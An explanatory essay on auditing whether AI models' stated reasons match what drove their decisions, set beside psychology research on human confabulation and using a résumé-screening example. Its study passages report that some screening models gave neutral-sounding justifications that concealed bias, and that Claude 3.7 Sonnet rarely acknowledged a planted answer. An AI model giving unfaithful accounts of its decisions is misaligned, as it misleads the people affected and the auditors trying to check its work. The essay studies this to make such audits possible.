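# Auditing AI Reasoning Compared with Human Reasoning

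## What it takes to test an explanation

Auditing AI reasoning means checking whether the reason an AI system gives for a decision is the reason that produced it. Psychologists have found in experiments that people also sometimes misstate the causes of their own choices. They usually have to detect this indirectly, because they can't return a person to the moment before a decision and rerun it with one detail changed. Researchers routinely rerun decisions this way with language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to text. Companies already use these models to screen job applicants, so a job application is a convenient example.

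### One rejection, two explanations

An accountant with 25 years of experience applies for a job that asks for two. A human recruiter reads her résumé and rejects her. At another company, a language model does the same. When she asks why, both answer "overqualified". Both answers are self-reports, meaning the reasons a person or model gives for its own decision. She could want to know several things about these answers.

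- Is it a good reason? Perhaps overqualified people get bored and leave. One can argue about this without knowing anything about the recruiter or the model.
- Did it move the decision? If the recruiter dislikes hiring anyone over 50, the accountant's experience may have had nothing to do with it.
- Does the speaker believe that it did? A recruiter with that dislike might be lying, or might sincerely think that experience was the problem. The sincere version is a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that is made up and does not draw on the real cause.

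The Ninth Circuit considered a claim that an applicant was "overqualified" in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Insurance Company of North America* (1995). Richard Pugh had over 30 years of experience when he applied to an insurer in 1988. The insurer interviewed four younger people with little or no experience in the field and eventually hired a 28-year-old with none. One manager testified that Pugh was overqualified and would probably have delved too deeply into simple accounts, wasting clients' time. Another could not specifically remember seeing the résumé but thought he had probably rejected it for looking unprofessional. The commission, which sued on Pugh's behalf, conceded that overqualification was a lawful reason if it was the true one, but argued that it masked age discrimination. The commission took the preference for novices as a sign of pretext, while the court took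 it as support for the insurer's claim that it truly believed Pugh was overqualified. The insurer won because the commission had no evidence that the reason was false. Nobody could test the reason by giving the managers the same résumé again with a different age on it.

With a model, researchers can do almost exactly that. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models screen résumés with names that signaled different races and genders. Once the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning. Reading these justifications did not expose the bias, partly because some of them may have been good reasons to turn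 someone down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, which the person believes favor it and acts on. In the entry's example, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax may well reduce child obesity, which would justify it, but ministers may have voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The entry adds explanatory reasons, which can explain an action without being normative or motivating. A bias that the recruiter is unaware of would be one of these.

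The mix-up is especially easy to make with moral explanations. Suppose the recruiter adds that it would be wrong to put the accountant in a job that wastes her abilities. A listener who agrees is likely to accept the explanation, even though agreement settles only whether the reason is good. According to the entry, moral reasons arguably apply to people whatever their motives, so someone who decided on other grounds can often still give a sound one.

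### How a language model reaches a decision

Testing an explanation of why the model rejected the résumé requires a rough picture of how the model works. A language model is a neural network, made up of connected layers of simple calculating units loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the strength of each connection a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then stay fixed, so the accountant's résumé changes only the activations, the temporary numbers inside the network while it processes the résumé.

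The network's output is a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A formula then turns scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(score of that word / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / τ) over all the words

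The setting τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the four words get probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software draws one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network to get the next word. A lower temperature raises the probability of the most likely word, so "all" goes to 59% at τ = 0.5 and 95% at τ = 0.1. Software can also take the most likely word every time, which removes chance, but the resulting prose is generic and repetitive, and developers rarely do it.

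Chance therefore played a part in the accountant's rejection. Suppose that when the model writes its verdict, "reject" has a probability of 70% and "interview" 30%. Given the same text up to that point, she would have gotten an interview in about three runs in ten. Part of the true answer to her question is that the model happened to sample "reject", and the explanation "overqualified" leaves this out.

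The timing of the explanation also matters. If the model gives its verdict first, the word "reject" is already part of the text from which it produces the explanation, so words that suit a rejection become more likely, whatever led to it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about how it reached those answers. Many current models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The reasoning is then part of the input to the verdict and can affect it, but it doesn't have to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal causal impact on the answers to math questions.

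### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

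Reading an explanation carefully does little to show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation would not need one, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a wrong answer, but none of the highlights would accurately show what the model relied on.

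Researchers often take the shortcut anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and found that 217 relied on the written reasoning as a real account of the model's workings. The same paper breaks faithfulness into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step was idle.
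- Causal dependence: the conclusion really rests on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning is not a rationalization of something already settled.
- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no critical cause, though it need not describe every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly in this list because it concerns whether a reason is any good. Barez and colleagues call the four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. The second statement seems right. If the model rejected the accountant because it took "CPA" for a criminal record, and said so, the explanation would be absurd but entirely faithful.

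Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) measures it as the difference between the factors that an explanation implies were influential and those that were. If experience and age both counted against the accountant, "overqualified" gives one of the two causes, so it is more faithful than an explanation that gives neither. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

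An explanation is *verifiable* if someone other than the speaker can test its claims, whether or not they prove true. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent splits a draft explanation of another model's behavior into separate claims, tests the uncertain ones with tools tied to that model, and marks each tested claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. Running the model itself counts as the most direct evidence when it can settle a claim.

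A verifiable explanation can be tested, but it can still be false. Suppose the screening model writes that it would have interviewed the accountant if she had five years of experience instead of 25. An auditor changes the number, runs the model a few hundred times, and finds that it still rejects her at the same rate, so the explanation was false. The human recruiter's explanation may be faithful but impossible to verify. Perhaps her experience really was what put him off, and he says so honestly, but he made the decision only once and kept no notes. A model's explanation can also become impossible to verify if its developer retires the model and deletes the weights.

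### The argument in premises

People who think AI reasoning is unusually open to audit are relying on something like this argument:

1. Researchers can copy a language model, reset it, rerun it and inspect its inner workings.
2. These operations reveal what moved the model's decision.
3. People allow few of these operations.
4. Therefore, researchers can test a model's explanations to a degree that they cannot match with people's explanations.

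*Premise 1.* *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages of that work over neuroscience. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, without noise, and the neurons stay the same between experiments. They can read the weights and easily switch a neuron off, and colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network. These advantages require access to the network itself. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let outsiders only send text and read the replies. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Evidence about exact replay, which means rerunning a model with everything the same, including any randomness, bears on this premise. So does the investigation of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving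 Anthropic's Claude models, which examined real events rather than a planned experiment.

*Premise 2.* Most of the experimental evidence on models belongs here, because every kind of test needs a further step from its result to a claim about causes. The tests include:

- counterfactual tests, which rerun the model with one thing changed;
- resampling, which runs it many times from the same point with fresh chance;
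- methods for reading activations;
- interventions, which deliberately change the input, the written reasoning or the activations to test a causal claim.

The accountant's résumé shows why the further step can be hard. If the auditor cuts her experience to five years and the model now offers an interview, the reason could be that she no longer seems "overqualified", or it could be age bias, since someone with five years of experience is also probably younger. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation can itself affect the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody observes the decision process directly. Researchers instead use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions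 can vary. The claim that explanations are often unfaithful also depends on such assumptions. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time. This counts against its explanations only if the tests correctly identified when the planted answer had changed the model's answer.

*Premise 3.* Evidence about people comes mainly from psychology, where experimenters can vary what a person sees but cannot erase the memory of it. Looking inside the brain is harder still. According to the 2021 essay, neuroscientists record from a limited number of neurons, cannot leave their probes in indefinitely, and study cells that change over time. In Pugh's case, the evidence consisted of two managers' testimony and a hiring record. The width of the gap in the conclusion depends partly on how much psychologists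 can learn from the "few" operations in the premise.

The conclusion is about testing. It would hold even if models explained themselves less faithfully than people do, provided that researchers could detect unfaithful explanations more often in models than in people. Philosophers dispute whether AI should also meet a higher standard than people, and concluding that it should would require a further premise about what people are owed.

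## How explanations given by people are tested

Psychologists usually test people's explanations by changing something in a situation without pointing it out. If the change affects people's decisions but they don't mention it when explaining them, their explanations have missed a cause. The method works well on groups but much less well on one person, such as a recruiter explaining why they turned down an accountant.

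### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the stockings.

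In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorizing the related pairs raised the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

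Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

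Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mostly by asking what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. For example, people would say they picked a pair of stockings for its quality rather than its position because only quality seems a plausible reason. On this view, people are often right about themselves, but only when the real cause is obvious enough that an outsider would have guessed it too. So a correct explanation doesn't establish *privileged access*, an ability to know one's own workings better than an outside observer with the same evidence.

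A later experiment shows how people's explanations can become accurate without better insight into their own judgments. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave 96 business students the file of a woman applying to be a social worker. They varied whether the file included her academic record, a serious car accident, and the fact that she had spilled coffee on the personnel director's desk. Students rated her on four qualities and said how much each item had affected each rating. Among those told to form an overall impression, the reported effects had a correlation of only 0.25 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Among those told to memorize the details, the correlation was 0.97. The two groups gave much the same explanations but made different judgments, and the memorizing group's judgments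 followed common-sense ideas about what ought to matter.

These findings don't show how often people's explanations are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

### What one shopper's denial proves

Smith and Miller replied in 1978. Smith and Miller objected to both the theory, which they thought no evidence could refute, and the statistics. The part that matters most here concerns comparisons between groups. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, a thesis that reviews the dispute, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows when applied to a shopper who took the right-most stockings and denied that position had mattered:

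1. The four-to-one ratio describes the shoppers as a group.
2. If position had no effect at all, about 13 of the 52 would have taken the right-most pair anyway.
3. So the people who took it may be a mixture. Position swayed some of them, and others would have taken that pair regardless. Denials from the second kind of shopper are true.
4. To tell which kind this shopper is, one would have to know what she would have done at that same moment with the pairs in another order.
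5. She doesn't know that either. She saw one arrangement, and even the experimenters could detect the effect only by comparing many choices.

The detergent experiment has the same problem. Suppose 10 out of 100 students say "Tide" without the cue and 20 out of 100 say it with the cue. The cue probably accounts for about 10 of the 20, but nobody can tell which 10. Nisbett and Wilson used this subtraction to estimate how many students each cue had influenced, then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. The results ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words far more people reported an influence than had probably experienced one. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, described the ideal recipe for proving that people lack self-insight, which was to deceive them, show each person only one version of the situation, and ask them to identify what the experimenter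 changed.

Even allowing for the objection, if position produced extra choices and nearly all the shoppers denied its influence, some of the denials were false. But the objection does mean that no particular shopper's denial can be shown to be false.

Averaging across participants can also hide self-knowledge. Smith and Miller reanalyzed data from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, comparing each participant's report with their own rating. MacCoun reports that they found small but significant correlations. People who said an item had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item.

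Researchers could avoid comparing different groups by showing one person several versions. Nisbett and Lee Ross objected in 1980 that this gives the person extra evidence, because she can watch her own choices and infer their cause as any observer might. Their objection seems right, as does Smith and Miller's about groups, so both methods have a problem. If researchers show the recruiter the accountant's résumé again with a younger age on it, he will remember the first one. If they wait until he has forgotten, his standards may have changed. If they use a second recruiter, they are back to comparing different people.

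*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different criticism of how people read the stockings study, arguing that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. A shopper might accurately report that the last pair felt smoother without knowing why it did. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't make "better quality" a complete explanation of her choice. Similarly, if age bias leads a recruiter to feel that an applicant wouldn't fit in, an accurate report of that feeling doesn't adequately explain to her why she was rejected.

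### Explaining a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual people's explanations of their choices. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every form of detection, including remarks in interviews afterward. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

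Some people explained their choice by citing features that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair cannot have caused the original choice, so that particular person's explanation is false. Other people praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, which suggests that they partly remembered their real choice.

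The implications for ordinary explanations are less clear. Independent raters found that explanations of swapped and real choices were equally emotional, detailed and certain. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and again found very few differences. People may make up both kinds, but the two sets might also sound alike because reasons such as "nice eyes" fit most faces, even if every explanation of a real choice were accurate. The swap also comes after the decision, so it shows that people will explain choices they didn't make but doesn't show what led to their real choices.

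*Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil and behavioral measurements to argue that many participants detect the swap without reporting it. It also suggests that people with a weak memory of their choice may accept the new card. If so, politeness or uncertainty accounts for part of the effect, and fewer of the explanations are sincere confabulations.

### Moral opinions

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the trick to morality in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). People filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. A hidden patch of glue then reversed the meaning of two statements, so the sheet showed the opposite of their views. When the experimenter asked them to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for a position they had rejected minutes earlier. They may have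 trusted the sheet over their memories, and the numbers they circled may not have meant much to them. Still, a listener could not have told from the quality of the argument that the speaker had first held the opposite view.

In research on *moral dumbfounding*, interviewers test people's moral explanations by arguing against them instead of using trickery. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students condemned this and gave reasons such as birth defects or emotional damage. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, sometimes saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that intuition produces moral judgments and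 that reasons mostly come afterward.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that many participants don't believe the story. Someone who thinks that incest is likely to damage the siblings, whatever the experimenter says, still has a reason and may well be acting on it. When Royzman and colleagues took such beliefs into account, very few people counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later reported that some people do admit to having no reasons, though the number depends on how researchers measure dumbfounding.

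Defeating someone's reason in an argument shows that it was a bad reason, or at least badly defended, but it could still have been what led them to their conclusion. People often keep a conclusion for a while after losing the argument for it, and a student who condemned the siblings because of the risk of birth defects might need more than a few minutes to change her mind.

### A hundred choices by one person

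Researchers can sometimes test one person's account of her own decisions. If she makes the same kind of decision many times, they can work out what generally sways her and compare that with what she says.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives an option the value

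V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is how the option scores on an attribute and each w is how much the person cares about it. With a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, a big home with a bad kitchen will usually beat a small one with a good kitchen. The researchers found the weights that best fitted each person's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. Afterward they asked people how much they had cared about each attribute.

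The two sets of weights matched well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it, which was easy, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People did less well at describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% identified it fully, compared with about 17% by guessing. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

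To test for privileged access, Morris and colleagues showed each chooser's decisions to an outside observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The choosers' reports still explained more of the variation in the fitted weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for movies. This is good evidence against the view that people know themselves only as an outsider would, but it isn't decisive, because the choosers might have drawn on memories of earlier choices that the observers didn't know about.

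Other studies of individuals found less accurate self-knowledge. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents rated the importance of school attributes and chose among hypothetical schools. On average, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the weights inferred from their choices. In 18% of the choices, the weights they stated would have led to a different school. MacCoun describes a study from around 1980 in which women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather. Their later estimates of what had affected their mood were far from the statistical results and almost identical to estimates made by strangers. In *Limits on Introspection*, people's estimates of how long they had taken on a task closely tracked the real times, except that they missed the delay caused by a second task. The accuracy of self-knowledge seems to vary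 a lot with what people are asked about.

Morris and colleagues' task may be one of the easier cases. The attributes were laid out in a table, the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they chose, and people had little reason to hide a preference for big kitchens. The researchers note that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases. Their method also recovers a pattern over 100 choices and assumes that the weights stay the same throughout. A researcher could give the recruiter 100 invented applicants, varying age and experience separately, and learn whether he generally counts age against people. The researcher would still have to infer whether he counted it against the accountant on the day he rejected her.

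### Watching and changing the brain

Brain recordings offer some evidence about single decisions. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, showed 30 people a face and a spiral on top of each other and let them choose which to focus on. A computer guessed each choice from signals recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The screen then showed the computer's guess or, a quarter of the time, the opposite, and people reported what they had focused on and how confident they were. Their reports matched the computer's actual guess 71% of the time when the screen showed that guess and 57% when it showed the opposite. When the screen showed the opposite, confident reports were less accurate than unconfident ones, matching the computer's actual guess 46% of the time compared with 66%. People were most likely to adopt the false answer when the brain signal for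 their own choice had been weak and variable.

The weak point is the computer's accuracy. It identified the right object only about 78% of the time in training trials where the researchers had told people what to focus on. When it is wrong, the "false" feedback is true, and an honest person who agrees with it appears to be confabulating. Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether such errors could explain their pattern of results and concluded that they didn't. That check supports the average results, but any single apparent confabulation could still be a decoding mistake.

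In a few medical cases, researchers have known what caused a person's action because they supplied the cause themselves. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces some of the research on people's blindness to their own deliberations back to split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech and a snowy scene to the other half. They asked him to pick related pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. Without mentioning the snow, which the half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen, he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

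Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported in 1998 that they could make a 16-year-old epilepsy patient laugh by passing a current through a small area of her frontal lobe. A weak current produced a smile and a stronger one produced laughter. Each time, she attributed her reaction to whatever was around, such as a picture of a horse or the people in the room. This is the closest human evidence to an experiment on a model, because the researchers could switch the cause on and off in one person. But laughing is very different from rejecting a job applicant, and doctors put electrodes in people's brains only for medical reasons.

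### Thinking aloud

In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that researchers should ask people to say their thoughts aloud as they have them, rather than explain themselves afterward. According to their theory, as MacCoun summarizes it, whatever a person has just been attending to stays briefly in short-term memory, and she can say it aloud with little extra effort. Later she can report only what she stored and can retrieve. Asking her why she did something is different, because the answer may never have been among her thoughts, in which case she has to infer it.

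Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested whether reporting one's thoughts affects performance in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who thought aloud did as well on their tasks as people who worked in silence (the average effect was a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero), although they tended to take longer. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than the silent groups, so asking for explanations changes the thinking they are supposed to reveal.

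Thinking aloud is still an incomplete record. A recruiter talking through the accountant's résumé might say "25 years, that's a lot" and never mention her age, because the bias affected his reaction to the number without becoming a separate thought. MacCoun's own experiment is consistent with this. He had participants evaluate 32 people from descriptions, and a third of the participants thought aloud as they did so. That group's later reports of what had influenced them were no more accurate than those of the other participants.

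### Fictitious applicants

Economists and sociologists who study hiring discrimination often test employers' decisions instead of their explanations. In a *correspondence audit*, they send employers invented applications that are equivalent except for a signal of race, sex or age. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago for a study published in 2004. Résumés with typically white names got callbacks about 10% of the time, and those with typically Black names about 6.5%. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names caused the gap. Karvonen and Marks tested screening models in the same way.

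An audit can show that discrimination is common even if every employer has a respectable explanation for every rejection, but it gives much weaker evidence about a single employer. A fair employer might have a 10% chance of calling any applicant, whatever the name. If researchers send one application of each kind, this employer will call only the white applicant 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9) by luck. Sending more applications helps, but a recruiter who gets 50 similar résumés in a week may become suspicious.

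In 2021, Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters studied how well discrimination by individual employers can be detected from a handful of applications per job. In one experiment, they estimated that at least 85% of the jobs that contacted both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants were discriminating. That would justify an investigation, but up to 15% of those employers might be innocent. Even a firm finding of discrimination would usually concern a job or a company, where several people may have handled the applications, and it would not show whether the person who wrote "overqualified" believed it.

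### History, cross-examination and witnesses

Others can check a person's explanation against what he said and did before and after the decision. If the recruiter has hired overqualified people before, or has often complained that they leave, that helps show whether the accountant's experience was really the problem. He may have told a colleague what he thought of the accountant before he had any reason to defend himself. He may also try to act consistently with the reason he gave, so his later decisions are further evidence. Rerunning a model produces no such evidence, although a company may have records of how the model treated other applicants.

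A lawyer can also question the recruiter under oath, follow up on vague answers and compare his account with other people's. In Pugh's lawsuit, one manager gave overqualification as the reason and another gave an unprofessional-looking résumé. Cross-examination is better at exposing lies and contradictions than sincere mistakes, since a recruiter who doesn't know that age affected his decision can answer every question honestly. Comparing that decision with his others is more useful for finding such mistakes.

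The US Supreme Court relied on such comparisons in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). At Timothy Foster's murder trial in Georgia in 1987, prosecutors removed all four Black candidates who had qualified for the jury and gave race-neutral reasons for each. They said they removed one of them, Marilyn Garrett, partly because she was divorced and, at 34, too young. They had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates and a white man of 21. Years later, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes, in which someone had highlighted the Black candidates' names in green and marked them with a "B". The Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one.

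## Replaying a model's decision exactly

Critics of the stockings experiment pointed out that nobody could send one shopper back to the same moment with the pairs in a different order. Researchers can sometimes do this with a language model. If a company saved the right information when its model rejected the accountant, researchers can run the model again and get the same rejection, word for word. Starting from this exact replay, they can change one thing and see whether the accountant would have gotten an interview. The replay alone doesn't reveal the reason for the rejection, because the model will write "overqualified" again whether or not that was the reason.

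### What to save

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, treats a model's output as a function of the weights, the prompt and a random seed. A seed is a number from which software generates all its "random" numbers, so the same seed always produces the same ones. In practice, a company would need to save more than that:

- The weights, in the exact form it used. Companies often round weights to fewer digits to save money, and this changes some answers.
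- The full input. This includes the company's standing instructions, the job description and any earlier messages as well as the résumé.
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature.
- The random seed, along with the method the software used to turn random numbers into words.
- The software versions, and the type and number of chips.
- Every tool result. If the model looked the accountant up online, the company needs to keep the text of the page that came back.

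Other programs around the model can also affect its answers. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Fable model described a classifier, a program that sorts requests, meant to detect people using the model to develop advanced language models. The system would then degrade the model's behavior without telling the user. Anyone who replayed such a request with the weights alone might get a better answer than the user did.

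Human decisions, such as the one in Pugh's lawsuit, rarely leave a record this complete.

### Eighty answers to one question

Even with all of this saved, a replay can fail because of rounding. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

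Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This rounding means that the order of a calculation can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Horace He shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

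He found that the order varies mainly with how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The accountant's result could therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the model at that moment. Many people had assumed that the order varies because a chip's processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. He found that this plays no part when a language model generates text, and repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result.

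He rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, though He had done little to speed up the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on his work later that month to offer deterministic output.

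The fix does not carry over from one machine to another, because a different chip or software version may round differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change answers significantly, especially in models that reason at length. This is a practical problem for replaying Claude's decisions. In a company video transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says the company serves Claude on four families of chips, each with its own software.

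Rounding changes the model's choice of word only when two words are nearly tied. If the model writes its verdict first and "reject" is much more probable than any other word, the verdict will be the same every time at a temperature of 0. If the model first writes thousands of words of reasoning, many of its word choices will be near-ties, and any of them could change the reasoning that follows.

### Three questions about one rejection

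The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the ladder of causation. Applied to the accountant, they are:

- Association: what goes with what? Did the model reject very experienced applicants more often than others?
- Intervention: what happens if we change something? If researchers remove her 25 years of experience from the résumé and run the model many times, how often does it reject her?
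- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this very run? The model did reject her. Would it have done so on that occasion without the 25 years?

*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) illustrates the gap between association and counterfactuals with President Kennedy's assassination. If Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, since Kennedy certainly died. But assuming Oswald acted alone, Kennedy would have lived if Oswald had not shot him. We judge the "did not" statement by looking for an explanation that fits the known facts, and the "had not" statement by changing what Oswald did and following the consequences.

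Resampling with new randomness shows how an intervention changes the probability of a decision. Suppose the model recommends rejecting the accountant in 40% of runs, but in only 30% when her experience is removed from her résumé. Her experience makes rejection more likely, but if she was rejected, she might have been rejected without it too. Similarly, the detergent experiment couldn't show which students the memorized words had influenced.

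Researchers often call this kind of rerun a counterfactual test, but in Pearl's terms it is an intervention, because each run is a new event with its own random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that work on language models uses these terms loosely, and propose a way to answer the counterfactual question properly.

### Keeping the luck the same

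Their method holds the chance element fixed. It relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible next word, the software draws a random number, called noise, and then picks the word with the highest total:

ln P(word) + noise(word)

Here P is the model's probability for the word and ln is the natural logarithm. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, each word wins with probability exactly P, so a word with a probability of 40% wins 40% of the time.

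Suppose that in the run that rejected the accountant, the noise was 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no".

| Résumé | Answer | P | ln P | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her experience | yes | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.9 | **−0.02** |
| With her experience | no | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Without it | yes | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.9 | −0.30 |
| Without it | no | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.2 | **−0.16** |

With her experience on the résumé, the model outputs "yes" and rejects her. If we remove her experience and keep the noise the same, it outputs "no", so her experience changed the decision in this run. If the noise for "yes" had been 1.5, the model would have rejected her either way.

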